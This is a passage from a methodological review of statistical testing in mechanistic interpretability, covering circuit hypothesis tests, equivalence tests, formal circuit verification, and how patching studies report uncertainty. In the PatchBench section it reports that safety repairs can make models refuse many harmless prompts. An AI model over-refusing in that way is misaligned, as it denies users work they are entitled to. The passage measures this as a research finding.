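The result is a percentage. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, 100% is the intact model's loss (its average prediction error) and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. An explanation based on three attention heads scored 88% when it specified how two of them work, 84% when it specified how the third works, and 72% when it specified all three. For a two-layer language model, a simple explanation of induction (continuing a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time) scored 35%, and a version with extra pathways scored 86%.

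It is hard to know whether 72% or 86% is good. A more specific explanation requires more replacements and so tends to score lower, even if it is more informative. Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, wrote a few months after publication that the biggest regret was being too sure how to interpret these numbers. Shlegeris later noted little follow-up and suspected this was partly because the method is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad.

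A high score can also be misleading. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing can't show which of them a component detects, however many such prompts the researcher adds. An explanation that leaves out parts of the model that work against the behaviour can score too high, because the replacements remove the effect of those parts.

### Five tests with p-values

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, divided the claims about a circuit into five tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls their work the closest existing version of the testing it recommends. The first three tests in the table are strict because they compare the circuit with an ideal. The last two only check whether it does better than random circuits.

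| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Reference distribution | What rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Distance of the observed share from 50% | Binomial | The circuit and the model differ |
| Independence | The scores of the rest of the model are unrelated to the full model's | HSIC, a measure of dependence | The same scores, shuffled | The rest of the model still carries task information |
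| Minimality | Removing this edge matters more than removing over 90% of random edges | Share of random edges with a smaller effect | Edges added to the circuit at random | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits it beats | Random circuits | The circuit is unusually faithful |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | Random circuits | The circuit is unusually important |

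The **equivalence** test is a version of the sign test. It counts the prompts on which the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.001 logits below the model on every prompt will therefore fail with enough prompts, while one that is 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half will usually pass. A perfect copy of the model ties on every prompt and so never outscores it, which the formula treats as the worst possible result. Shi and colleagues skipped the calculation for circuits that match their model by construction and counted them as passing.

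The **independence** test removes the circuit and scores the rest of the model on each prompt. It then compares these scores with the full model's using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is large when prompts with similar scores under the full model also have similar scores under the remainder. HSIC can detect both linear and nonlinear relationships. The p-value is the share of random shuffles of the full model's scores that give a larger HSIC than the original order.

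A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit lacks part of the mechanism. For example, GPT-2's preference for certain names could raise or lower both scores on the same prompts.

The **minimality** test compares the effect of removing each circuit edge with the effect of removing an unnecessary one. To estimate the latter, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record the average absolute change in the score. They did this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than and 1,000 times for the other tasks. A circuit edge counts as unnecessary if its effect is larger than that of significantly fewer than 90% of these random edges, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges in the circuit. An edge with a larger effect than 85% of the random edges therefore still counts as unnecessary, and one such edge is enough for the circuit to fail.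 The test also assumes that the added paths do nothing useful. If the circuit is missing something important, some of the paths may restore it, which makes the circuit's own edges look weaker.

### Beating random circuits

Shi and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 0.2 for their IOI circuit without a reference point for judging whether that was good. The sufficiency test uses random circuits as the reference point. It builds each one by adding random paths from input to output until the circuit reaches a chosen size, then measures how far the circuit's scores are from the full model's.

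With 100 random circuits, a required share q* of 0.9 and a significance level of .05, the p-value for w wins is the probability of at least w successes in 100 trials with a 90% chance of success each:

| Wins out of 100 | p-value |
|---|---|
| 94 | .117 |
| 95 | .058 |
| 96 | .024 |
| 97 | .008 |

The candidate must therefore beat a random circuit at least 96 times. A circuit that truly beats 95% of random circuits would pass only 44% of the time, so drawing more random circuits is worthwhile. With fewer than 29, even a candidate that beats all of them can't pass, because 0.9²⁸ is .052, above the .05 threshold.

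Random circuits of the same size are often a weak baseline. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, compared its circuit with random attention heads from the same layers. On one measure of how strongly the model favours the right label, the circuit scored −0.28. A random set of about the same size scored −0.65, close to the −0.69 for no heads at all, so beating it showed little more than beating an empty circuit would have.

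Larger random circuits make the test harder to pass. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits, which come from much smaller models, beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

Those percentages depend partly on circuit size, so they don't rank the four circuits by quality. If a random circuit included each edge independently with probability 0.9, it would contain all of a 25-edge circuit 7% of the time, but almost never all of a 250-edge one. A large circuit can therefore beat big random circuits because nearly all of them lack some edge that it needs. Shi and colleagues sampled whole paths rather than single edges, so their figures would differ. They suggest setting q* no higher than 1 − η, where η is the share of random circuits that contain the candidate, since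 those circuits should do about as well as the candidate.

In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did significantly more damage than removing random edges from outside that circuit. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model.

When Shi and colleagues increased the size of the random circuits, they found that, surprisingly, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the candidate circuit for IOI and Greater-Than. This happened when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. The researchers conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

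*Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. Some of its discovery methods found more faithful circuits than others, but the rest of the model was almost uniformly unfaithful once a circuit was removed. A necessity test would therefore have shown little difference between the better and worse circuits.

### Results for six circuits

Two of the six circuits come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of a given token. The induction circuit comes from a two-layer model. The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model and predicts the next argument name in a description of a Python function. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are from GPT-2 small.

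| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | – | Pass | Pass (p = 1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (p = .669) | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (p = .01) | Unclear |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail (p = .01) | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fail | Fail (p < .001) | Fail |

According to the original table's caption, a tick marks a rejected null hypothesis. But a circuit passes these three tests when the null is not rejected, and in the paper's text and appendix a tick means a pass.

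The paper also contradicts itself about the docstring circuit. The main table and text say that the circuit passes the minimality test, but the appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the random ones. The main text adds that some of the circuit's edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness, so it probably contains at least a few unnecessary edges.

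Shi and colleagues then removed edges, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's roughly 1,000 edges with little loss of faithfulness. They don't mention using separate prompts to rank the edges and to measure the smaller circuits, so these percentages may be slightly optimistic.

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits therefore fail all three strict tests but clearly outperform random circuits. These results are compatible because a circuit can contain much of the mechanism for a task while also including unnecessary edges and omitting other parts of the model that contribute.

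### When a small sample helps the circuit

Too little data makes the null harder to reject. This makes a circuit less likely to pass the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, which require rejecting the null, and more likely to pass the strict tests, which require failing to reject it.

The equivalence test can pass a poor circuit when the dataset is small. If a circuit scores worse than the model on all six prompts in a dataset and the tolerance is 0.1, the p-value is 0.6⁶ + 0.4⁶ = .051. This is above .05, so the circuit passes, and no circuit can fail with six prompts or fewer. With 30 prompts, a circuit that truly outscores the model on 30% of prompts passes 72% of the time. Detecting with 80% power that this circuit is outside the tolerated range takes about 150 prompts.

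The induction circuit's result on the independence test, which it passed, needs the same caution. Its dataset contains 40 text sequences, and a p-value of .669 could mean either that the rest of the model has no relevant information or that the test couldn't detect it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this kind of error for the equivalence and independence tests.

The Bonferroni correction also makes the circuit more likely to pass the test, because it makes each edge harder to classify as unnecessary. The effect is small when there are many random edges. For a circuit with 1,000 edges and 10,000 random ones, the correction lowers the share of random edges that a circuit edge has to beat from about 89.5% to 88.8%.

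None of this undermines the failures of the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, because those were rejections of the null hypothesis. The direction of the null matters for interpreting passes, and would matter most to a researcher using these tests on a small dataset.

### Making closeness the thing to prove

Medical researchers have long had a standard method for showing that two treatments are practically equivalent. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the version called two one-sided tests (TOST). The researcher chooses a margin δ, and the null hypotheses are that the true mean difference is at least δ or at most −δ. For a circuit, let d be its score minus the model's on each prompt. The two statistics are

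t₁ = (average d + δ) / standard error

t₂ = (average d − δ) / standard error

The researcher can declare the circuit equivalent only if t₁ is significantly above zero and t₂ is significantly below zero. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie between −δ and δ, the rule given earlier for negligible patching effects.

Suppose the full model's mean logit difference is 3.56 and the researcher will accept a gap of 10%, so δ is 0.36. The circuit's scores average 0.10 below the model's, and the differences between the two have a standard deviation of 1.2.

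| Prompts | Ordinary test against zero | 90% interval | TOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | p = .68 | −0.51 to 0.31 | Inconclusive |
| 400 | p = .10 | −0.20 to 0.00 | Equivalent |

An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, but only the larger experiment shows that the circuit is close to the model. If the true difference is zero, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is approximately

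n = (1.645 + 1.28)² · σ²/δ² ≈ 8.56 · σ²/δ²

which is 96 here. If the circuit's true mean is 0.10 below the model's, the requirement rises to about 132. Shi and colleagues' test could also be reversed in this way, by requiring the 90% interval for the share of wins to lie between 40% and 60%. That would take at least 214 prompts.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend stating the margin prominently and justifying it. They cite a fixed convention from pharmacology, where the 90% interval for the ratio of a new drug's measurements to the reference drug's must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Interpretability has no such convention. As a last resort, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This would be a poor choice for circuits, because smaller datasets would give wider margins, and having little data would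 again be an advantage.

The average difference can still be small when large errors on individual inputs cancel out. In a two-input example from the blog post *Interpretability As A Science*, the original model has losses of 0.4 and −0.2 and the altered model has losses of −2.9 and 3.1, but both pairs add up to 0.2. The post therefore recommends comparing the models input by input. Its null hypothesis is that the models differ, as in TOST.

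One test averages the absolute gap between the circuit's and the model's outputs across prompts, and requires the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for that average to be below a chosen margin. If the gap averages 0.50 logits over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.60, the standard error is 0.06 and the upper end is 0.50 + 1.66 × 0.06 = 0.60 logits. The circuit passes with a margin of 0.70 logits but not with 0.36.

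### The missing uncertainty over prompts

The sampling unit in the sufficiency test is the random circuit, and every circuit runs on the same fixed dataset. The p-value therefore describes what would happen with new random circuits, not with new prompts. A researcher could run the test on a single prompt, draw 10,000 random circuits and get a very small p-value.

Suppose a candidate wins 96 of 100 comparisons, ten of them narrowly. In each narrow win, the candidate's true average error is 1.0, the random circuit's is 1.2, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts. With 40 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.24, so a new dataset would reverse each narrow win about 20% of the time. If the other 90 results stay the same, the candidate would win about 94 comparisons on a typical new dataset and fail the test.

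The bootstrap can account for this uncertainty without rerunning the model. The researcher stores the error of all 101 circuits on each prompt, resamples the prompts (or the templates, if prompts share them), recomputes the 101 averages and counts how many of the other circuits the candidate beats. If the count falls below 96 in many resamples, the original pass depended on the particular prompts. Each resample has to use the same prompts for every circuit, as in any paired comparison.

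*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* covers more of this uncertainty than Shi and colleagues do. It selected each group of heads on one set of prompts and tested it on a new set, comparing it with the same number of random heads from the same layers. One group, called readers, had an effect of −0.74, compared with 0.02 for the random heads. The paper also gives an interval of −0.50 to −0.09 around the circuit's score of −0.28.

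The final circuit in that study has 189 heads and performs better on its own than the intact model. It would easily pass a comparison with random heads, but a circuit that outperforms the model hasn't reproduced its behaviour, so an equivalence test should reject it. The study reports groups of heads and doesn't claim that the circuit is minimal.

### Circuits with mathematical guarantees

A statistical test draws a conclusion about a population from a sample, but for small networks researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit's output stays close to the model's on every input in a continuous region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join the full network and the circuit into one larger network that receives a single input. A verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, then checks that the two outputs never differ by more than a set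 tolerance.

Their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier can prove that the circuit remains within the tolerance. They compared it with a version that checks sampled inputs instead, and produced 100 circuits with each method for each of four image tasks.

| Task | Proven robust, sampled checks | Average size, sampled checks | Average size, proofs | Average time, proofs |
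|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proof-based algorithm accepts only robust circuits, so all the circuits it found were robust. The more useful finding is how often circuits that passed on sampled inputs failed on nearby ones, and how few extra components were needed to prevent this. The sampled checks took less than a second.

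Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the replacement activations. Circuits found using zeros or averages, the usual choices, were robust in only 33% to 63% of cases when those activations could vary over a continuous range. This certification addresses a weakness in Shi and colleagues' tests, which use one replacement method for each task.

Proofs also make minimality more precise. Suppose a circuit has three components that output x₂, x₁ and x₁, each either 0 or 1, and combines them with exclusive-or, so that the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ doesn't change the output. Hadad and colleagues call such a circuit locally minimal. In a subset-minimal circuit, no group of components can be removed either, and a cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest that works. Shi and colleagues test edges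 one at a time, so even a circuit that passes their minimality test could contain a group of edges that it doesn't need.

The simple removal algorithm always finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that certain combinations of their guarantees have this property. Ordinary faithfulness scores may lack it, since faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell as Shi and colleagues removed more edges in their IOI experiment.

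These guarantees cover small regions around the chosen images, so they don't show how the circuit would behave on a new image from elsewhere in the population. Anani and colleagues instead certify the discovery process against a limited number of changes to the dataset, with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. Verification is still too slow for large models, and Hadad and colleagues tested only small vision networks. Language models add another difficulty because prompts consist of separate tokens, so a region around one prompt's internal representation may contain no other sentence. A proof for that region would then provide no evidence about a second IOI prompt.

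## How published patching studies report uncertainty

Nobody appears to have counted how many activation patching papers report confidence intervals, significance tests or corrections for multiple tests. Méloux and colleagues write that circuit discovery results are "seldom reported with uncertainty estimates or stability analyses", but they give no count to support this.

Older surveys counted how often machine learning papers in general report uncertainty. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) searched the text of the 194 papers accepted at ICLR 2017, a large machine learning conference. The phrase "confidence interval" occurred in 11 papers, and terms such as "p-value" or "t-test" in 11 others. A text search like this can overcount, because some papers mention a t-test without running one. It can also undercount, because it would miss a paper that put standard errors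 in every figure but used none of the listed terms.

*NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018) reviewed 121 machine learning papers and found confidence intervals in about 30% of them and a formal statistical comparison of models in 3%. It cites an earlier survey of another conference, covering 1999 to 2003, that found intervals or similar quantities in 19% to 48% of papers, depending on the year. Both surveys predate the main patching papers, so they describe only the wider field from which patching research grew.

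### What the conference checklist asks for

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, has authors state in a checklist whether their paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars, or other information about statistical significance. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reprints the guidelines for this item. To answer "Yes", a paper must report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support its main claims. Error bars may show one standard deviation or one standard error if the paper says which. If the errors have not been checked for normality, the paper should preferably report a bar of two standard errors rather than claim a 96% confidence interval.

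The checklist is good evidence that the field expects authors to report uncertainty, but its requirements are loose. It sets no minimum sample size and does not mention multiple testing. Its examples of what an error bar might capture include the train/test split, random initialisation and random drawing of a parameter, which mostly come from experiments that train models. In a patching study, the model is already trained and the main source of variation is the choice of prompts.

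Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) answered "Yes" on the checklist for *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They looked for the components of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that affect its choices between sooner and later rewards. Their error bars show one standard deviation across prompt pairs, with 71 pairs in one patching experiment and 160 in another. These bars satisfy the checklist, but if the pairs are independent, a 95% interval for the mean would be about a quarter as long as the bars with 71 pairs and a sixth as long with 160.

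The study has better evidence that its main result doesn't depend on one set of prompts. The attention layer at layer 24 had the largest effect of any attention layer in both patching experiments and in a gradient-based analysis, each of which used a different kind of prompt. This agreement supports the ranking but doesn't show how precisely any of the three measured the size of the effect.

### Do deterministic results need error bars?

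Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) answered "No" to the same question in *PatchBench*. They use "activation patching" differently, for methods that adjust a model's activations to stop it from giving harmful answers, so their scores aren't patching effects. But their reason for omitting error bars would apply to almost any patching study.

PatchBench has 50 harmful prompts for each model, all of which the unrepaired model answered when it should have refused. The evaluation runs the repaired model on each prompt, on 19 harmful variants of it and on ten harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. The prompts are fixed and the model's outputs are deterministic, so a second run gives the same scores. Canesse and colleagues call the results "exact scores on this evaluation set" and compare them to accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

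The scores are accurate for those prompts, just as patching a single IOI pair gives a result with no sampling error. But they don't show how a repair would do on other prompts. Suppose a repaired model responds properly to 80% of the 500 harmless prompts. If those prompts were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±3.5 points. If the ten prompts built around each harmful one always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be only 50, and the interval would be about ±11 points.

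Whether a paper needs such an interval depends on what it claims. PatchBench mainly found that a repair can make a model refuse many harmless prompts while leaving its score on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged. One clear case is enough to show that this can happen. A claim that one repair method is better than another for jailbreaks in general would need an interval, preferably a paired one, since every method runs on the same prompts.

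Even then, the interval would describe an unusually harmful set of failures. Canesse and colleagues ranked each model's candidate failures by harmfulness, reviewed the top 200 and kept the 50 most serious. Resampling those 50 would not show how a repair performs on milder failures. The researchers report that results were stable when they generated the nearby prompts with a second language model, but that check does not cover the choice of failures.

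For a patching heatmap, the same reasoning would excuse a paper from error bars only if it claimed nothing beyond its own prompts.

### How recent studies report their results

Recent patching studies still rely on methods from a few early ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, measures a component's effect with a procedure that Vig and colleagues introduced to language models in 2020. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) disrupts a model's input and then restores single activations, following Meng and colleagues (2022). The copying study uses ACDC, the edge-removal method introduced by Conmy and colleagues (2023). The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues (2022) is still a standard test case.

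**Held-out prompts.** MIB includes separate test data. For IOI, it has training, validation, public test and private test sets of 10,000 prompts each, which share no templates, names or objects. Researchers can't tune a method to the private test set because they can't see it and have to submit their results for scoring.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) scanned eight layers at three token positions on 128 questions from one benchmark, chose one layer at each of two positions, and then patched those sites on 512 questions from a different benchmark. Because selection and testing used different questions, an effect on the second set is unlikely to be a product of the search. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report the position at which someone has altered their activations. It selected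 attention heads using ordered digits as position labels, then used the same heads with other labels and on held-out trials.

Other studies hold data out in ways that support narrower conclusions. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines how the labels on examples in a prompt can override their meaning. It ran cross-validation over 20 random orders of the same eight examples, testing on five orders at a time. This shows whether the result depends on the order, but not whether it would hold with eight different examples. The study of verbal confidence averaged its replacement activations over 100 trials that weren't in the test set. This keeps test trials out of the averages, but does not correct for choosing patching sites by their results.

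*Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests whether models plan rhymes in advance. It patches the last word of a line of verse and checks the ending of the next line, using five prompt pairs with 20 samples each. Its 95% intervals come from a cluster bootstrap, which suits this design but works poorly with only five clusters, one per prompt pair. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the largest effect at any layer was 0.48, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.72. A t interval on five pair averages with the same spread would run from about 0.11 to 0.85. Neither interval accounts for the layer having been chosen because its effect was the largest.

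The paper describes the peak effects as rising smoothly with model size, from 0.54 at 8 billion parameters to 0.73 at 14 billion and 0.74 at 32 billion. The intervals are 0.35 to 0.72, 0.46 to 0.97 and 0.55 to 0.93, so the data are also compatible with no increase. A paired comparison on the five prompt pairs would test the trend better.

The table lists 13 patching studies, all from 2026 except MIB. Each has entries in at least two of the four columns. A dash means only that the table has no entry, and the study may still have used the practice.

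| Study | Prompts | Error bars | Correction for multiple tests | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues (MIB) | 50 to 10,000 per test set | None in the main results | – | Yes, including a private test set |
| *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* | 512 | – | – | Yes, sites chosen on 128 others |
| *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* | – | 95% intervals, in an appendix | – | Yes |
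| *In-Context Fixation* | 20 orders of eight examples | – | – | New orders of the same examples |
| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | 200 | – | – | 100 others, for replacement values only |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 5 pairs, 20 samples each | 95% cluster bootstrap | – | – |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | 71 and 160 pairs | One standard deviation | – | – |
| Pandey | – | Paired bootstrap | Benjamini–Hochberg, 18 cells | – |
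| Cui and colleagues | 50 or 100 pairs | 95% bootstrap | Benjamini–Hochberg, 119 comparisons | – |
| Niu and colleagues | 500 | 95% bootstrap | – | – |
| *Semantic Gravity Wells* | 250 | 95% bootstrap | – | – |
| *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* | 100 | One standard deviation | – | – |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | 1,050 per run | – | – | Yes, including other datasets |

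The selection rule favours papers that report these details, so the table can't show how common any practice is. The practices it lists vary widely, with sample sizes from five pairs to thousands of prompts.

MIB's main results have no error bars. This matters most for its smallest dataset, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, where each test set has only 50 questions. On the smallest model tested on this task, two methods for finding where the model stores the position of the right answer scored 96% and 100% at their best layers. If each score came from 50 questions, the gap would be two questions, and an exact 95% confidence interval for the lower score would run from 86% to 99.5%.

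Intervals would also help explain a surprising result in the benchmark. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, exact edge patching found circuits whose behaviour was further from the full model's than those found by its gradient approximation, with a distance score of 0.49 against 0.16, although the exact method should find better circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the cause might be that they used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow. They also note that both methods score edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Running the gradient method on the same reduced set of examples would show how much of the gap comes from sample size.

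### Where the uncertainty appears in a paper

Some papers calculate the right quantities but put them where readers may miss them. Pandey marks significance in the main figure without correcting for multiple tests and gives the corrected values in an appendix. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* plots average effects in the main text and gives the intervals in an appendix, which the figure caption mentions.

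Readers also need to know what was resampled. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) bootstraps over types of target token, whereas Im and colleagues resample source prompts. Both produce 95% intervals or similar ranges, but those in the 2026 paper describe how the result might change with other token types, while those from Im and colleagues describe how it might change with other prompts.

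A p-value alone is even less informative. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* swapped activations between two contexts of the same word and measured how closely the output then matched the other context's. For one set of words, the overlap rose from 0.28 in early layers to 0.95 in late ones, reported with H = 338.94 and p < .0001. H is the Kruskal–Wallis test statistic. The test assumes independent groups, but here the data for every group of layers come from the same word pairs. An increase this large would surely remain significant in a paired analysis, though a smaller one might not. In either case, an interval for the change within each word pair would be more informative.

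Quirke is unusually open about this kind of gap, stating that its earlier experiments on moving attention-head activations between prompts report single estimates, with incomplete intervals and corrections. Those experiments include the comparison of clock-time problems described earlier. The difference of 0.129 nats between its two effects may therefore be noise, but Quirke's conclusion depends on the two effects being similar.

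For later experiments, Quirke reports Clopper–Pearson intervals (exact intervals for a proportion), bootstrap intervals for differences, and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections. Clopper–Pearson intervals avoid the bootstrap's problem with samples that contain only zeros. If an intervention succeeds on none of 50 prompts, the interval still extends to 7%. Quirke treats a zero as evidence against an effect only if the experiment passed preset checks that it was working properly.

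### An audit of causal assumptions

The closest thing to a systematic audit of this literature examined a different kind of reporting. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether interpretability papers state the assumptions that their causal claims need. For activation patching they list three:

- The components in the proposed circuit account for all the causal routes to the behaviour.
- The patch does not activate a dormant route that the model doesn't normally use.
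- The metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

Using more prompts can't establish any of these. If a patch works by activating a dormant pathway, a larger sample just estimates the wrong effect more precisely.

Lin and Liu report two main audits, one of ten papers and one of 30. In the first, one person coded the ten papers using evidence from their main texts. None had a section dedicated to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part, including Wang and colleagues' IOI paper. The other four, including Conmy and colleagues' paper on ACDC, did not state them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three more partly did so.

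In the larger audit, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. They again found no dedicated section, but an abstract would rarely show whether a paper has one. The coders often disagreed. They gave the same code for 57% of papers on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 papers used a validation score in place of an assumption. Under the stricter rule, two of the seven activation patching papers did so, the lowest share for any method.

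Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say that their results do not estimate how common the problem is. Even if the papers had been a random sample, finding none with a dedicated section would be compatible with up to 31% of all papers having one.

They propose that a paper making a causal claim should say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, list its assumptions in a numbered section, include a test or sensitivity analysis for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They want conferences to add these requirements to their checklists. These requirements would complement the NeurIPS question on error bars, since a paper could meet all five with only five prompts and no interval, or report excellent intervals without stating any causal assumptions.

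### Proposals for reporting guidelines

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., ACL 2026) calls for a shared system for checking interpretability research. It begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because they used different methods.

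The paper proposes an online platform to collect replications, criticisms, negative results and small extensions, which are now scattered across forums and chat servers. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and an auditing system would track the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. The paper cites precedents in other fields, such as biologists' minimum reporting standard for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

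Lan and colleagues give some high-level examples of guidelines but don't aim to set specific ones. For activation patching, they suggest using several prompt distributions and tracking how the outcome varies between them. For interpretability in general, they recommend testing on random or complete slices of the data, reporting negative cases and running the method on baselines such as random models. They want any standards to be minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

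This advice is more about differences in method than sampling error. That fits the example that motivated it, because narrower intervals would not have reconciled two studies that used incomparable methods. But the suggestion to track variation between prompt distributions includes no numbers for how many distributions to use, how many prompts to draw from each or how large a difference should count as a conflict.

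Other researchers have made more specific statistical recommendations. Méloux and colleagues want papers to routinely report bootstrap resampling and stability measures, including the circuit overlap discussed earlier. Bogdan's post suggests reporting, alongside any average, how many independent units show the effect. For example, in one of Bogdan's analyses, two measures of how sentences in a model's reasoning influence each other were positively correlated in 18 of 20 responses.

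A patching paper could do the same without running more experiments. For the earlier component, with an average effect of 0.30 logits and a standard deviation of 1.2, the effect would be positive on about 60 of 100 prompt pairs if effects are normally distributed. Reporting that count beside the 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.54 would show readers that the mean is probably above zero and that the patch often has the opposite effect.
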